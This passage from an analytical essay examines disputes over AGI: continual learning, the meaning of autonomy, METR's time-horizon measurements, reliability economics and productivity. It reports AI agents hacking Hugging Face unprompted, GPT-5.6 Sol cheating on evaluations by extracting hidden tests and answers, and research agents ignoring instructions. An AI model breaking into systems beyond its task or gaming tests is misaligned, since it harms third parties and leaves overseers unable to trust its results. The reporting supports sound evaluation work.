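The word "learns" is also ambiguous. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praises how efficiently Astra learns to solve new environments. He means learning within a game. The Standard harness keeps the model's notes only until the game ends, and the published scores don't show whether Astra plays its hundredth game better after playing 99 others. Patel could therefore accept every number in the table and still hold his view about the video editor.

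### Notes against weights

The remaining questions are factual. Can a model with frozen weights and good notes do as well over months as one whose weights change, and which of the two costs more?

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks continual learning is a distraction. He wrote in his newsletter that if companies keep scaling up their systems, they will get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem may not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel has said that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if all they can do is write text files from session to session. One reason, he argues in a June 2026 essay, is that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. He also thinks it wasteful that companies spend 30–50% of their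 computing power serving users while the models learn nothing from it.

The saxophone story may make notes look less useful than they are. The next student can't play because she lacks a skill, and no text can give it to her. A model that already writes well may lack only information, such as that its employer hates long introductions, and a note can supply that. How useful notes are to a model depends on how much of the job requires skills it lacks.

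Giving a model the relevant information isn't always enough, either. When Karpathy was building a small chatbot, he wrote his own code to synchronize eight processors, and the models helping him kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They kept to habits from training even with his code in front of them. That was in 2025, and newer models may do better.

A model with notes has to reread them every time, but its developers can test it once and know that its weights will not change. A model whose weights change needs repeated training and probably repeated safety tests, but it can use what it has learned in every later session without rereading anything. Patel expects that copies of such a model could do different jobs and pool what they learn. Pathways AI imagines a remote worker whose weights update overnight and which remembers how a task went wrong 200 days ago.

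An experiment could settle most of this. Give the same job for six months to four kinds of worker:

1. a model with frozen weights and no memory between sessions;
2. the same model with the best available notes and retrieval;
3. the same model with notes and nightly updates to its weights, based on the same experience;
4. newly hired people.

Every month, the employer would grade the models' and new employees' work on new tasks without knowing who did it. The researchers would also retest the models on old skills to catch forgetting, and count all costs, including the hours engineers spend preparing training data. The experiment would need to cover several jobs, and at least one should depend on judgments that are hard to put into words, since Patel expects notes to fail there first. The researchers should compare how much each worker improves, because a model may start far ahead of a new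 employee and never get better.

If Patel is right, the second worker will soon stop improving while the people keep improving, and only changes to the weights could close the gap. If Lambert is right, the second worker will keep pace with the people. The third worker might also do worse than the second because the nightly updates damaged what the model already knew, which would suggest online updating is not ready.

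Patel asked for learning as easy, organic and seamless as a human's, and those words could start another verbal dispute. Suppose the model with notes matched the people for six months, at a similar cost, in every job the researchers tried. A critic might still say that it had not really learned, because its weights had not changed. Unless the critic could name a task at which the model would eventually fail because its weights were frozen, the two sides would be arguing only about the word "learned".

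## Autonomy: how much current systems do without a person

An AI that learned a job as well as a person would still be a poor replacement if somebody had to check on it every ten minutes. OpenAI's Charter accordingly requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that language models are already generally intelligent, think that intelligence requires no autonomy. The parties use "autonomy" in at least three senses, so these positions may be less opposed than they look.

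### Three senses of "autonomy"

- **autonomy(task):** the system finishes a task that somebody has specified, without further help.
- **autonomy(planning):** the system takes a broad assignment and decides for itself which steps and subgoals to pursue, when to change course and when the work is good enough.
- **autonomy(ends):** the system has aims that nobody gave it, and decides what is worth doing at all.

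If an engineer asks an agent to make a program run twice as fast and it does so without her help, she has relied on autonomy(task). If she asks only for a better program, the agent needs autonomy(planning), because it has to work out whether speed is the problem. An agent with autonomy(ends) might abandon her program to pursue a goal of its own that it ranked higher.

In the spring, Brockman used an example of autonomy(task) to explain why he thought OpenAI was close to AGI. In his story, reported by R&D World, an engineer who had already decided what to build gave a model a design document. The model wrote the software, added ways to measure its performance and improved it until it was what the engineer had hoped for. Huang's imaginary agent, which creates a billion-dollar app, would need autonomy(planning), because it would have to think of the app itself. Will Conner suggested at Daily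 Nous that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. He probably meant autonomy(ends), because he thought this requirement ruled out agents, which already set themselves subgoals.

Even people who agree that AGI must be autonomous may therefore disagree about what it must do. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which experts estimated when "unaided machines" would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate was 2047. A machine could meet that standard while caring only about its employer's instructions, and Conner might still deny that it was generally intelligent.

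Chen and colleagues accept that AI systems are acting more independently. According to Johnson, they say that growing autonomy adds nothing to the systems' intelligence but makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. Danks, one of the four, worries about systems that can affect the world without a human in between. His dispute with Conner looks verbal, because if we ban the word "intelligence", they can agree that current models work towards goals that people give them and that it would matter a great deal if the models stopped.

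It might not be wholly verbal if Conner also believes that a system without its own goals will do worse at some kinds of work, such as noticing that it has been asked the wrong question. Researchers could test that. But a bad result would not change Chen's verdict, because his standard is the individual human, and plenty of intelligent people are poor at choosing problems. The prediction therefore fails Chalmers's test for being part of their dispute. (Whether intelligence without ends of its own would be real intelligence is a harder question, and no performance test will answer it.)

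The Charter includes autonomy for a different reason, which is to pick out machines that could take over people's work. Chen and colleagues can accept that such machines would be important and still leave autonomy out of their definition of "intelligence". That leaves the factual question of how much human direction current systems need. Most of the evidence is about AI research, because AI companies study their own staff.

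### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. Such a system needs only autonomy(task). Fortune (2026) contrasts it with the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028, which could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

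OpenAI made the measurements itself, using an AI classifier that read records of what researchers had asked agents to do and judged whether the agents had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI's definition of the intern already includes supervision, so the need for supervision doesn't show that the system falls short of that definition.

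The intervention figure is rough because "at least one intervention" covers both a reminder about where to save a file and a correction that kept the task from failing.

On 18 November OpenAI published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, which reports the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October that share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. These figures are not directly comparable with September's, because the denominator is different. For example, if agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks and need help with 35 of those 60, then 58% of the successes needed help and 25% of all the tasks succeeded without it.

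The share also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn what agents do well and delegate only that, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The rate could also fall while the agents improve, if researchers give them harder work.

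The November report also includes researchers' accounts of where their ideas came from, which bear on autonomy(planning). For Astra, the people responsible for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to a person and said that models had helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people. This is soft evidence, because it is hard to remember who thought of what in a collaboration, but it suggests that the distinction between carrying out a plan and helping to make it is becoming less clear.

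### What "leads" means at Anthropic

On 17 September Anthropic reported that, by its R&D Automation Index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The term "leads" comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and proposes rating each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. The last column of the table uses the August figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the share for "collaborates" is calculated by subtraction.

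| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2: not used, marginal or assists | Nothing, or speeds up parts of the task | Mostly drives the work | Under 10% |
| 3: collaborates | Large parts of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions, joins the parts together | About two thirds |
| 4: leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects its course, approves the result | 26% |
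| 5: autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing | None |

In ordinary English, the person who leads a project usually decides what it is for. On Epoch's scale, a system that "leads" has received a request and works under somebody who can overrule it. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, used an even stronger verb, "drives". On Epoch's scale, the claim that Claude leads a quarter of the research is compatible with the claim that people direct all of it.

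The top rating has a similar problem. Epoch's wording applies to single tasks, so a program that watched training runs all night and fixed any problems could earn a 5. Mint's description of the same level requires a system to identify a problem, determine what work it requires, and develop, test and deploy a solution. That is much closer to autonomy(planning). Anthropic says that Claude has reached this level in none of the work it measured, which is a smaller concession under Mint's description than under Epoch's.

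Claude also did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Epoch calls its own scale "quite subjective". Whether a task gets a 3 or a 4 depends on whether a person directed the work closely, so a rater with a slightly different idea of "closely" could report a very different share. The rise since February is large enough that it is probably real, but the 26% figure is imprecise.

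Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or to the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

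That is a clear division between autonomy(planning) and autonomy(task), but it describes what people delegate, and they might keep decisions that Claude could handle. Claude also did more on its own for experts, taking about twelve actions per instruction, compared with about five for novices. An agent can therefore look more autonomous because its user gave it better instructions.

A company report from October found that agents inside Anthropic spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. This suggests that the agents need people often, but waiting time also depends on how many people are available to answer. One person may be running a dozen fast agents, each of which needs a single quick answer and has to wait its turn. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains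 Why* quotes an engineer who faced "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The number of interventions per finished task would be a more useful measure of autonomy.

The closest thing to an outside check came in November from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unpublished results and interviews with employees. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the improvement to the use of AI in research. But it also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. So someone who cares about AGI because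 it would speed up AI research might have less reason to care about autonomy than they thought.

METR's staff acknowledged a serious weakness in their study. Anthropic could censor confidential material and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual.

### Research without a supervisor

Many of these figures concern tasks that somebody had already defined. "Open-ended" work should test autonomy(planning) better, but the meaning of that phrase also varies. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude Code's success rate on "open-ended" coding problems rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic had a language model classify the problems, and "open-ended" meant that the solution and the criteria for success were unclear, which could describe an awkward bug that takes an afternoon to fix.

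Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the phrase for something much harder. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent assigned to each question. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for computing hardware and full web access, but could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

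The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and much like their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

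The agents had a good deal of autonomy(task), but they failed mostly because they had too little autonomy(planning). One agent set aside 42 hours to explore different methods and settled on one after five. The other tried several ways of detecting a certain kind of change in data, abandoned them all after small experiments, and wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. One of the authors called this "a huge leap". The agents' own automated reviewers rejected every draft, often for the reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both had well over half of their model budget left.

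Kirgis and colleagues logged every human intervention in these runs. They fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a rewrite because the drafts were unreadable. They never told the agents what to investigate. OpenAI's count of "one or more interventions" would still class both runs as assisted, because it doesn't distinguish this kind of help from directing the research.

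The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness and saw much the same failures, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't explain them. But both models are older than Astra, and OpenAI's November figures suggest that agents have improved since. The study is therefore good evidence about agents in mid-2026 but weaker evidence about agents at the end of the year.

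The study by Kirgis and colleagues also doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, since most people could not write a NeurIPS paper in six days either. It matters more for claims that AI can take over research, though Kirgis and colleagues concede that much AI progress may come from improving scores on fixed measures, where agents have already beaten experts in several tests.

### Acting outside instructions

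In July, OpenAI found that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which nobody had wanted them to do. Some people might think that the year's incidents, including this one, settle the question of autonomy, because a system that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative seems about as autonomous as a machine could be.

The autonomy in dispute, though, is the kind that lets an employer hand over a job and get back what they wanted. An employee who burgles a competitor to win a contract shows initiative, but any sensible employer would then supervise them more closely. After the incident, OpenAI likewise paused some training for two weeks, tightened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. The agents needed more human oversight, so the incident, if anything, counts against their having the autonomy that the Charter describes.

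Agents that can break into a well-defended system must be able to carry out many steps without help, which is part of autonomy(task). But such an incident is poor evidence of autonomy(ends), because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its assignment is still pursuing the assignment. Many departures from instructions are less dramatic. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues exceeded the page limit and ignored the rules about how long to explore, which they had acknowledged early on, and one never used the paid review it had been told to get. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of their instructions as the harness condensed their long sessions, which would not be a sign of independence.

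### Counting interventions

The factual dispute could be settled, but nearly all the evidence so far comes from companies describing themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said in January that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated the work, and proposes other measures for companies and outsiders to track.

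The most useful measure for this dispute would be how often people intervene in long, open-ended work, as counted by outsiders. The outsiders would need to choose the assignments before anyone knew how the agents would do, include those that researchers abandoned, and define an intervention in advance. Renewing an expired password, approving a finished step and telling the agent that it is solving the wrong problem are all interventions, but only the last does the agent's planning for it. Kirgis and colleagues' logs already allow such distinctions for a handful of runs. Anthropic has said that it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees', so a larger count may soon be feasible, provided that Anthropic doesn't remove the evidence again.

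The same outsiders should count how often human workers need help. A human researcher doing a day's work for a new employer would probably ask a question or two, which nobody would hold against them. OpenAI found that people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but that rate is hard to judge because its September post doesn't include a comparable figure for a competent new colleague. If agents needed redirecting no more often than skilled people do on projects lasting weeks, critics could no longer deny that they were autonomous in the sense the Charter requires. If they needed it ten times as often, Brockman would have to rely on a definition of AGI that doesn't mention autonomy, as he already seems to do.

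## Reliability: how often systems fail and what failure costs

An agent that can work for a week without help can still make mistakes the whole time. Some people judge a system by the best it can do, and others by what they could trust it to do, so the same results can lead them to opposite conclusions. Both conclusions appear in the title of Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

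Many participants in the dispute cite METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Mollick used it in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* to show that AI went from a four-minute task in 2024 to "17 hours of human work" by April 2026. Marcus complained in the spring, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that the chart requires only 50% success, which "does not address reliable performance". Neither misreads it. Mollick mentions the 50% himself, and Marcus doesn't doubt that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, could solve practically all of METR's tasks at that rate.

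### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the chart works. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who finished it, an average that limits the influence of a few very slow people. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which shows the agent's chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those percentages.

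The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also warns that its professionals start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might need much less time.

Nathan Witkin points out other limits in *Against the METR graph*, some of them taken from METR's own list. Every task has to be one a computer can score, none involves working with other agents, and very few punish mistakes. The chart also counts an agent that would have wiped a customer's records the same as one that left a small bug.

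METR's chart also leaves out how often people fail. METR averages only the successful human times, so a reader who sees that a model fails half of its eight-hour tasks can't tell how many skilled people new to the tasks would have failed them too. This omission favours Marcus's reading. Chen and colleagues, who excuse the models' false statements because people make them too, could fairly object to it.

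### One model, two horizons

The table gives both horizons for four models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), written when GPT-5 came out. Estimates of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon range from 3 hours 6 minutes to 4 hours, the figure technology writer Ramez Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Task suite |
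|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | older |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | older |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | older |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min to 4 h | newer |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. The best model could now complete much longer tasks half the time, but the tasks it could complete four times out of five were barely longer than before. Mythos Preview then raised both horizons by a large factor. METR says that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the years, which is compatible with one of them barely changing for a few months.

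These figures are imprecise. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimates changed although the models had not. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 still ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

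METR can locate a model's limit only if its suite contains enough tasks that the model fails, and by spring it was running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." As models solved more of the suite, the estimates also depended more on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Since May, METR has warned on its page that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and Mollick's figure of 17 hours is just above that limit.

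In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. "Can finish" presumably still means half the time, and Marcus's complaint about the chart in May would also apply here.

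### When the model cheats

A time horizon also depends on what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

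R&D World reports three estimates of Sol's 50% time horizon, which differ in how METR treated attempts that involved cheating. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, the latter more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

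These figures measure different things about the same runs. The 11.3-hour figure reflects how often Sol did what METR asked in the way METR allowed, which is close to what an employer wants to know. The 270-hour figure reflects how often it passed by any means. Neither measures how often Sol could have solved the tasks honestly, because a model that finds the answer doesn't need to work it out. METR could find that out by fixing the tasks and running them again. The choice among the three numbers depends partly on what "success" means, but the honest success rate is a matter of fact that nobody has measured.

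Sol's behaviour also complicates the idea that better models are more reliable. When an agent gets stuck and reports it, anyone can see that it failed, but when it extracts the answer and submits it, the result looks like success. METR needed automatic searches and several human reviewers to catch this. METR adds that its prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of Sol.

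### A hundred steps

Small error rates add up over a long job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability s, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance that the whole job succeeds is then s^100. At 99% per step, that is about 37%. To succeed at 80% of such jobs, the agent needs a per-step success rate of 0.8^(1/100), or about 99.8%. To succeed at 50%, it needs about 99.3%. Moving from METR's 50% reading to its 80% reading therefore means cutting the errors per step by about two thirds, from roughly 7 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

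Real agents correct some of their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps finishes 61% of 100-step jobs if it corrects half of those mistakes, and 90% if it corrects nine out of ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", together with better reasoning and use of tools. So what models can do at their best has grown partly because they have become more reliable, and the two sides' arguments treat peak ability and reliability as more independent than they are.

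But the hundred-step picture does not fit METR's own data very well. If an agent ran the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For GPT-5 it was less than a fifth, and for Opus 4.5 less than a tenth. These models failed more short tasks and finished more long ones than a constant risk would produce, so something other than length, perhaps the kind of task, determined a large share of the outcomes.

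METR publishes no 99% horizon. It says that measuring one properly would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. METR fits its curve on a logarithmic scale of time, and extending the curve through Opus 4.5's two readings implies that the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds, which isn't credible. Marcus is right that there is no data at 95% or 99%, but the missing data doesn't show that the models would do badly there.

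### What a failure costs

How reliable a system has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose that a correct result is worth V, that a wrong result nobody catches costs L, and that checking costs c every time, whatever it finds. If the system is right with probability p, the average gain from using it once is pV − (1 − p)L − c. This is positive when

p > (L + c) / (V + L).

The formula underrates checking because it assumes that checks catch no failures. If a check catches nine failures in ten and catching one adds no cost, L/10 replaces L. The table shows the success rate needed to make use worthwhile when a correct result is worth $100 and a check costs $5.

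| Cost of an uncaught failure (L) | Required success rate if the check catches no failures | Required success rate if the check catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | 5% |
| $100 | 52.5% | 13.6% |
| $400 | 81% | 32.1% |
| $1,000 | 91.4% | 52.5% |
| $10,000 | 99.1% | 91.4% |

The top row might describe suggesting titles for a newsletter, where a bad suggestion does no harm and a system that is usually wrong is still worth using. The bottom row might describe changing the software that pays a company's staff. The required success rate rises from 5% in the top row to over 99% in the bottom row, although the system and the value of its work stay the same. A good check lowers the required rate a great deal, and a perfect one would lower it to 5% in every row.

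We can also use the formula to find how costly a failure can be before a given success rate is too low. With the same V and c and a check that catches nothing, a 50% success rate is enough if an uncaught failure costs no more than $90. The 95% that Marcus mentions becomes necessary only at $1,800, or eighteen times the value of a success. Somebody who quotes the 50% horizon is in effect assuming that a failure loses about as much as a success gains, and somebody who asks for 95% is assuming that it loses much more.

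This comparison is with not doing the task at all. An employer who could give the task to a person instead has to ask whether the person or the system would do it more cheaply, which METR has also tried to measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already worked on for two years. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to have made progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were noise.

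### What "can do" implies

The word "can" doesn't imply a fixed success rate. If a chess player who has beaten a grandmaster once says she can beat grandmasters, nobody will think her a liar. But a driver who scrapes the next car every second time cannot park. The difference is roughly the one in the table, since losing a game does the chess player little harm and every scrape costs the driver money.

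So part of the quarrel over METR's chart is verbal. Without the words "can do", Mollick's claim about Mythos Preview would be that, given one prompt, it has at least a 50% chance of completing software tasks of about 16 hours. Marcus accepted this in May, but added that the task lengths at 80% reliability are much shorter, as METR also found. Huang's claim about a billion-dollar app relies on an even weaker sense of "can", in which one success among thousands of agents is enough.

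Mollick also writes that small gaps in a system's ability can create a large need for people, which is close to Marcus's point. They may still disagree about whether reliability is likely to improve soon, and evidence on that question could change both men's verdicts on AGI. Mollick's definition requires a system as good as most experts, and unpredictable failures count against that. The same evidence wouldn't change the verdict of Chen and colleagues, because their standard allows for errors.

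### Whether failures are becoming rarer

Systems are becoming more reliable on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes for o3 to more than three hours for Mythos Preview. The new task suite probably explains part of that ninefold increase, but not all of it.

The results on ordinary work are much less impressive. OpenAI and Google have published how often their own staff's agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates from these data that the agents reach 80% success at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that a common extrapolation, which predicts METR's horizons from a model's score on a general capability index, gives lengths 41 times as great for Google and 33 times as great for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implies.

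Some of that gap arises because the two figures time different people. METR times people new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR would call two hours long could take 12 minutes for the researcher who delegates it. The 16 minutes is also Naam's own estimate. He raised OpenAI's number because some requests were ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools broke, which meant deciding how many failures to blame on the model. But even after allowing the full factor of ten for expertise, a gap of three or four times remains, which suggests that METR's clean tasks overstate what the models can do in practice.

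METR itself has also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it. At OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 69% of communication tasks from August to October, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

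### Whether anyone can predict them

A system that fails half its tasks is far more useful if we know which half. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and succeeded only sometimes on the rest. METR uses this result to explain why a two-hour horizon means neither an even chance of success on every two-hour task nor a clean split between tasks the model can always do and tasks it never can.

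A user who could recognise the first group in advance could delegate only those tasks and almost never see a failure. A user who could not, but could check results easily and without error, could run each task several times and keep any correct result. If GPT-5 succeeds on half its attempts in the mixed group, one attempt at each task would complete about half of all the tasks, and repeated attempts would complete nearly two thirds. Repeating tasks in the last group would only waste money. A tool with a 50% success rate can therefore be fairly dependable or very frustrating, depending on whether the user can predict or check its results.

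*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates this kind of consistency from success. It calls an agent consistent in outcome if it reliably succeeds or reliably fails on repeated attempts at the same task, so an agent that always fails the same tasks scores well. It also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to anyone auditing the work, and whether its costs stay similar. GPT-5 was consistent in outcome on roughly two thirds of the tasks in METR's middle range, but someone who has never tried a task still has to guess whether it is one of them. The commenter at Daily Nous said that nobody can predict where a language model will go wrong. Researchers could test this by asking experienced users to predict an agent's results on new tasks and comparing their accuracy with how well they predict a colleague's results.

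### Whether checking is cheap

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result. A proof checker rejects invalid formal proofs, so a system that produced one valid proof in twenty attempts could still be worth running. This helps to explain why the strongest claims for AI come from mathematics. Automatic checking also makes it easier to train models in these subjects, because reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) works best where a program can tell which results are good. Models are therefore improving fastest at the work where their failures do the least harm.

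Elsewhere, checking takes an expert's time. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Infobae reports that some of the company's researchers complained of "AI slop" that they must review carefully before scaling anything up. Yet in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The poll was small, and the respondents work for the company that makes the model. But their preference makes sense even if agents complete only about a third of the longer tasks unaided, because these researchers are unusually good at spotting bad work.

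Checking may also take longer as tasks get longer. Suppose that a reviewer needs a day to check a week's work, that the work saves the five days it would take a person, and that the review misses any mistakes. If an uncaught mistake wastes another five days, the formula gives a required success rate of 60%. If it sends a team in the wrong direction and wastes 20 days, the required rate is 84%, well above the 50% success rate used for METR's best-known time horizon.

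For some work, nobody has a good way to check the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers whose agents wrote the rejected conference papers, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. It can take months to discover that a research direction was a bad choice, and by then the people who relied on it have already suffered the consequences.

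## Economic impact: why capability and output diverge

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the official figure for growth in output per hour in American businesses outside farming, which was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It also gives averages of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019 and 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s but no faster than its average since the end of 2019, a period that includes almost three years before ChatGPT existed. If today's systems are close to the human-level machines that Todd thinks could make growth much faster, it doesn't show in the national statistics.

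People who agree about these figures draw opposite conclusions from them, and neither side needs the word "AGI" to make its case. Some take the figures as evidence that the systems are less capable than their makers claim, and others reply that powerful technologies always take a long time to change an economy.

### Able to do the work, or already doing it

One part of the disagreement is verbal. OpenAI's Charter asks for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and we can read that in two ways:

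- **work(able):** some system could do most paid work as well as people if employers let it.
- **work(done):** AI systems are in fact doing most paid work.

Work(able) could be true while work(done) was false, just as a vaccine can be effective before anybody has received it. Nobody in the dispute claims work(done). Aguilera Briones wanted evidence that AI was replacing labour broadly, which is close to asking for work(done). Chen and colleagues regard profit as only a possible result of intelligence, so they would not ask for work(done) or for evidence of broad labour replacement.

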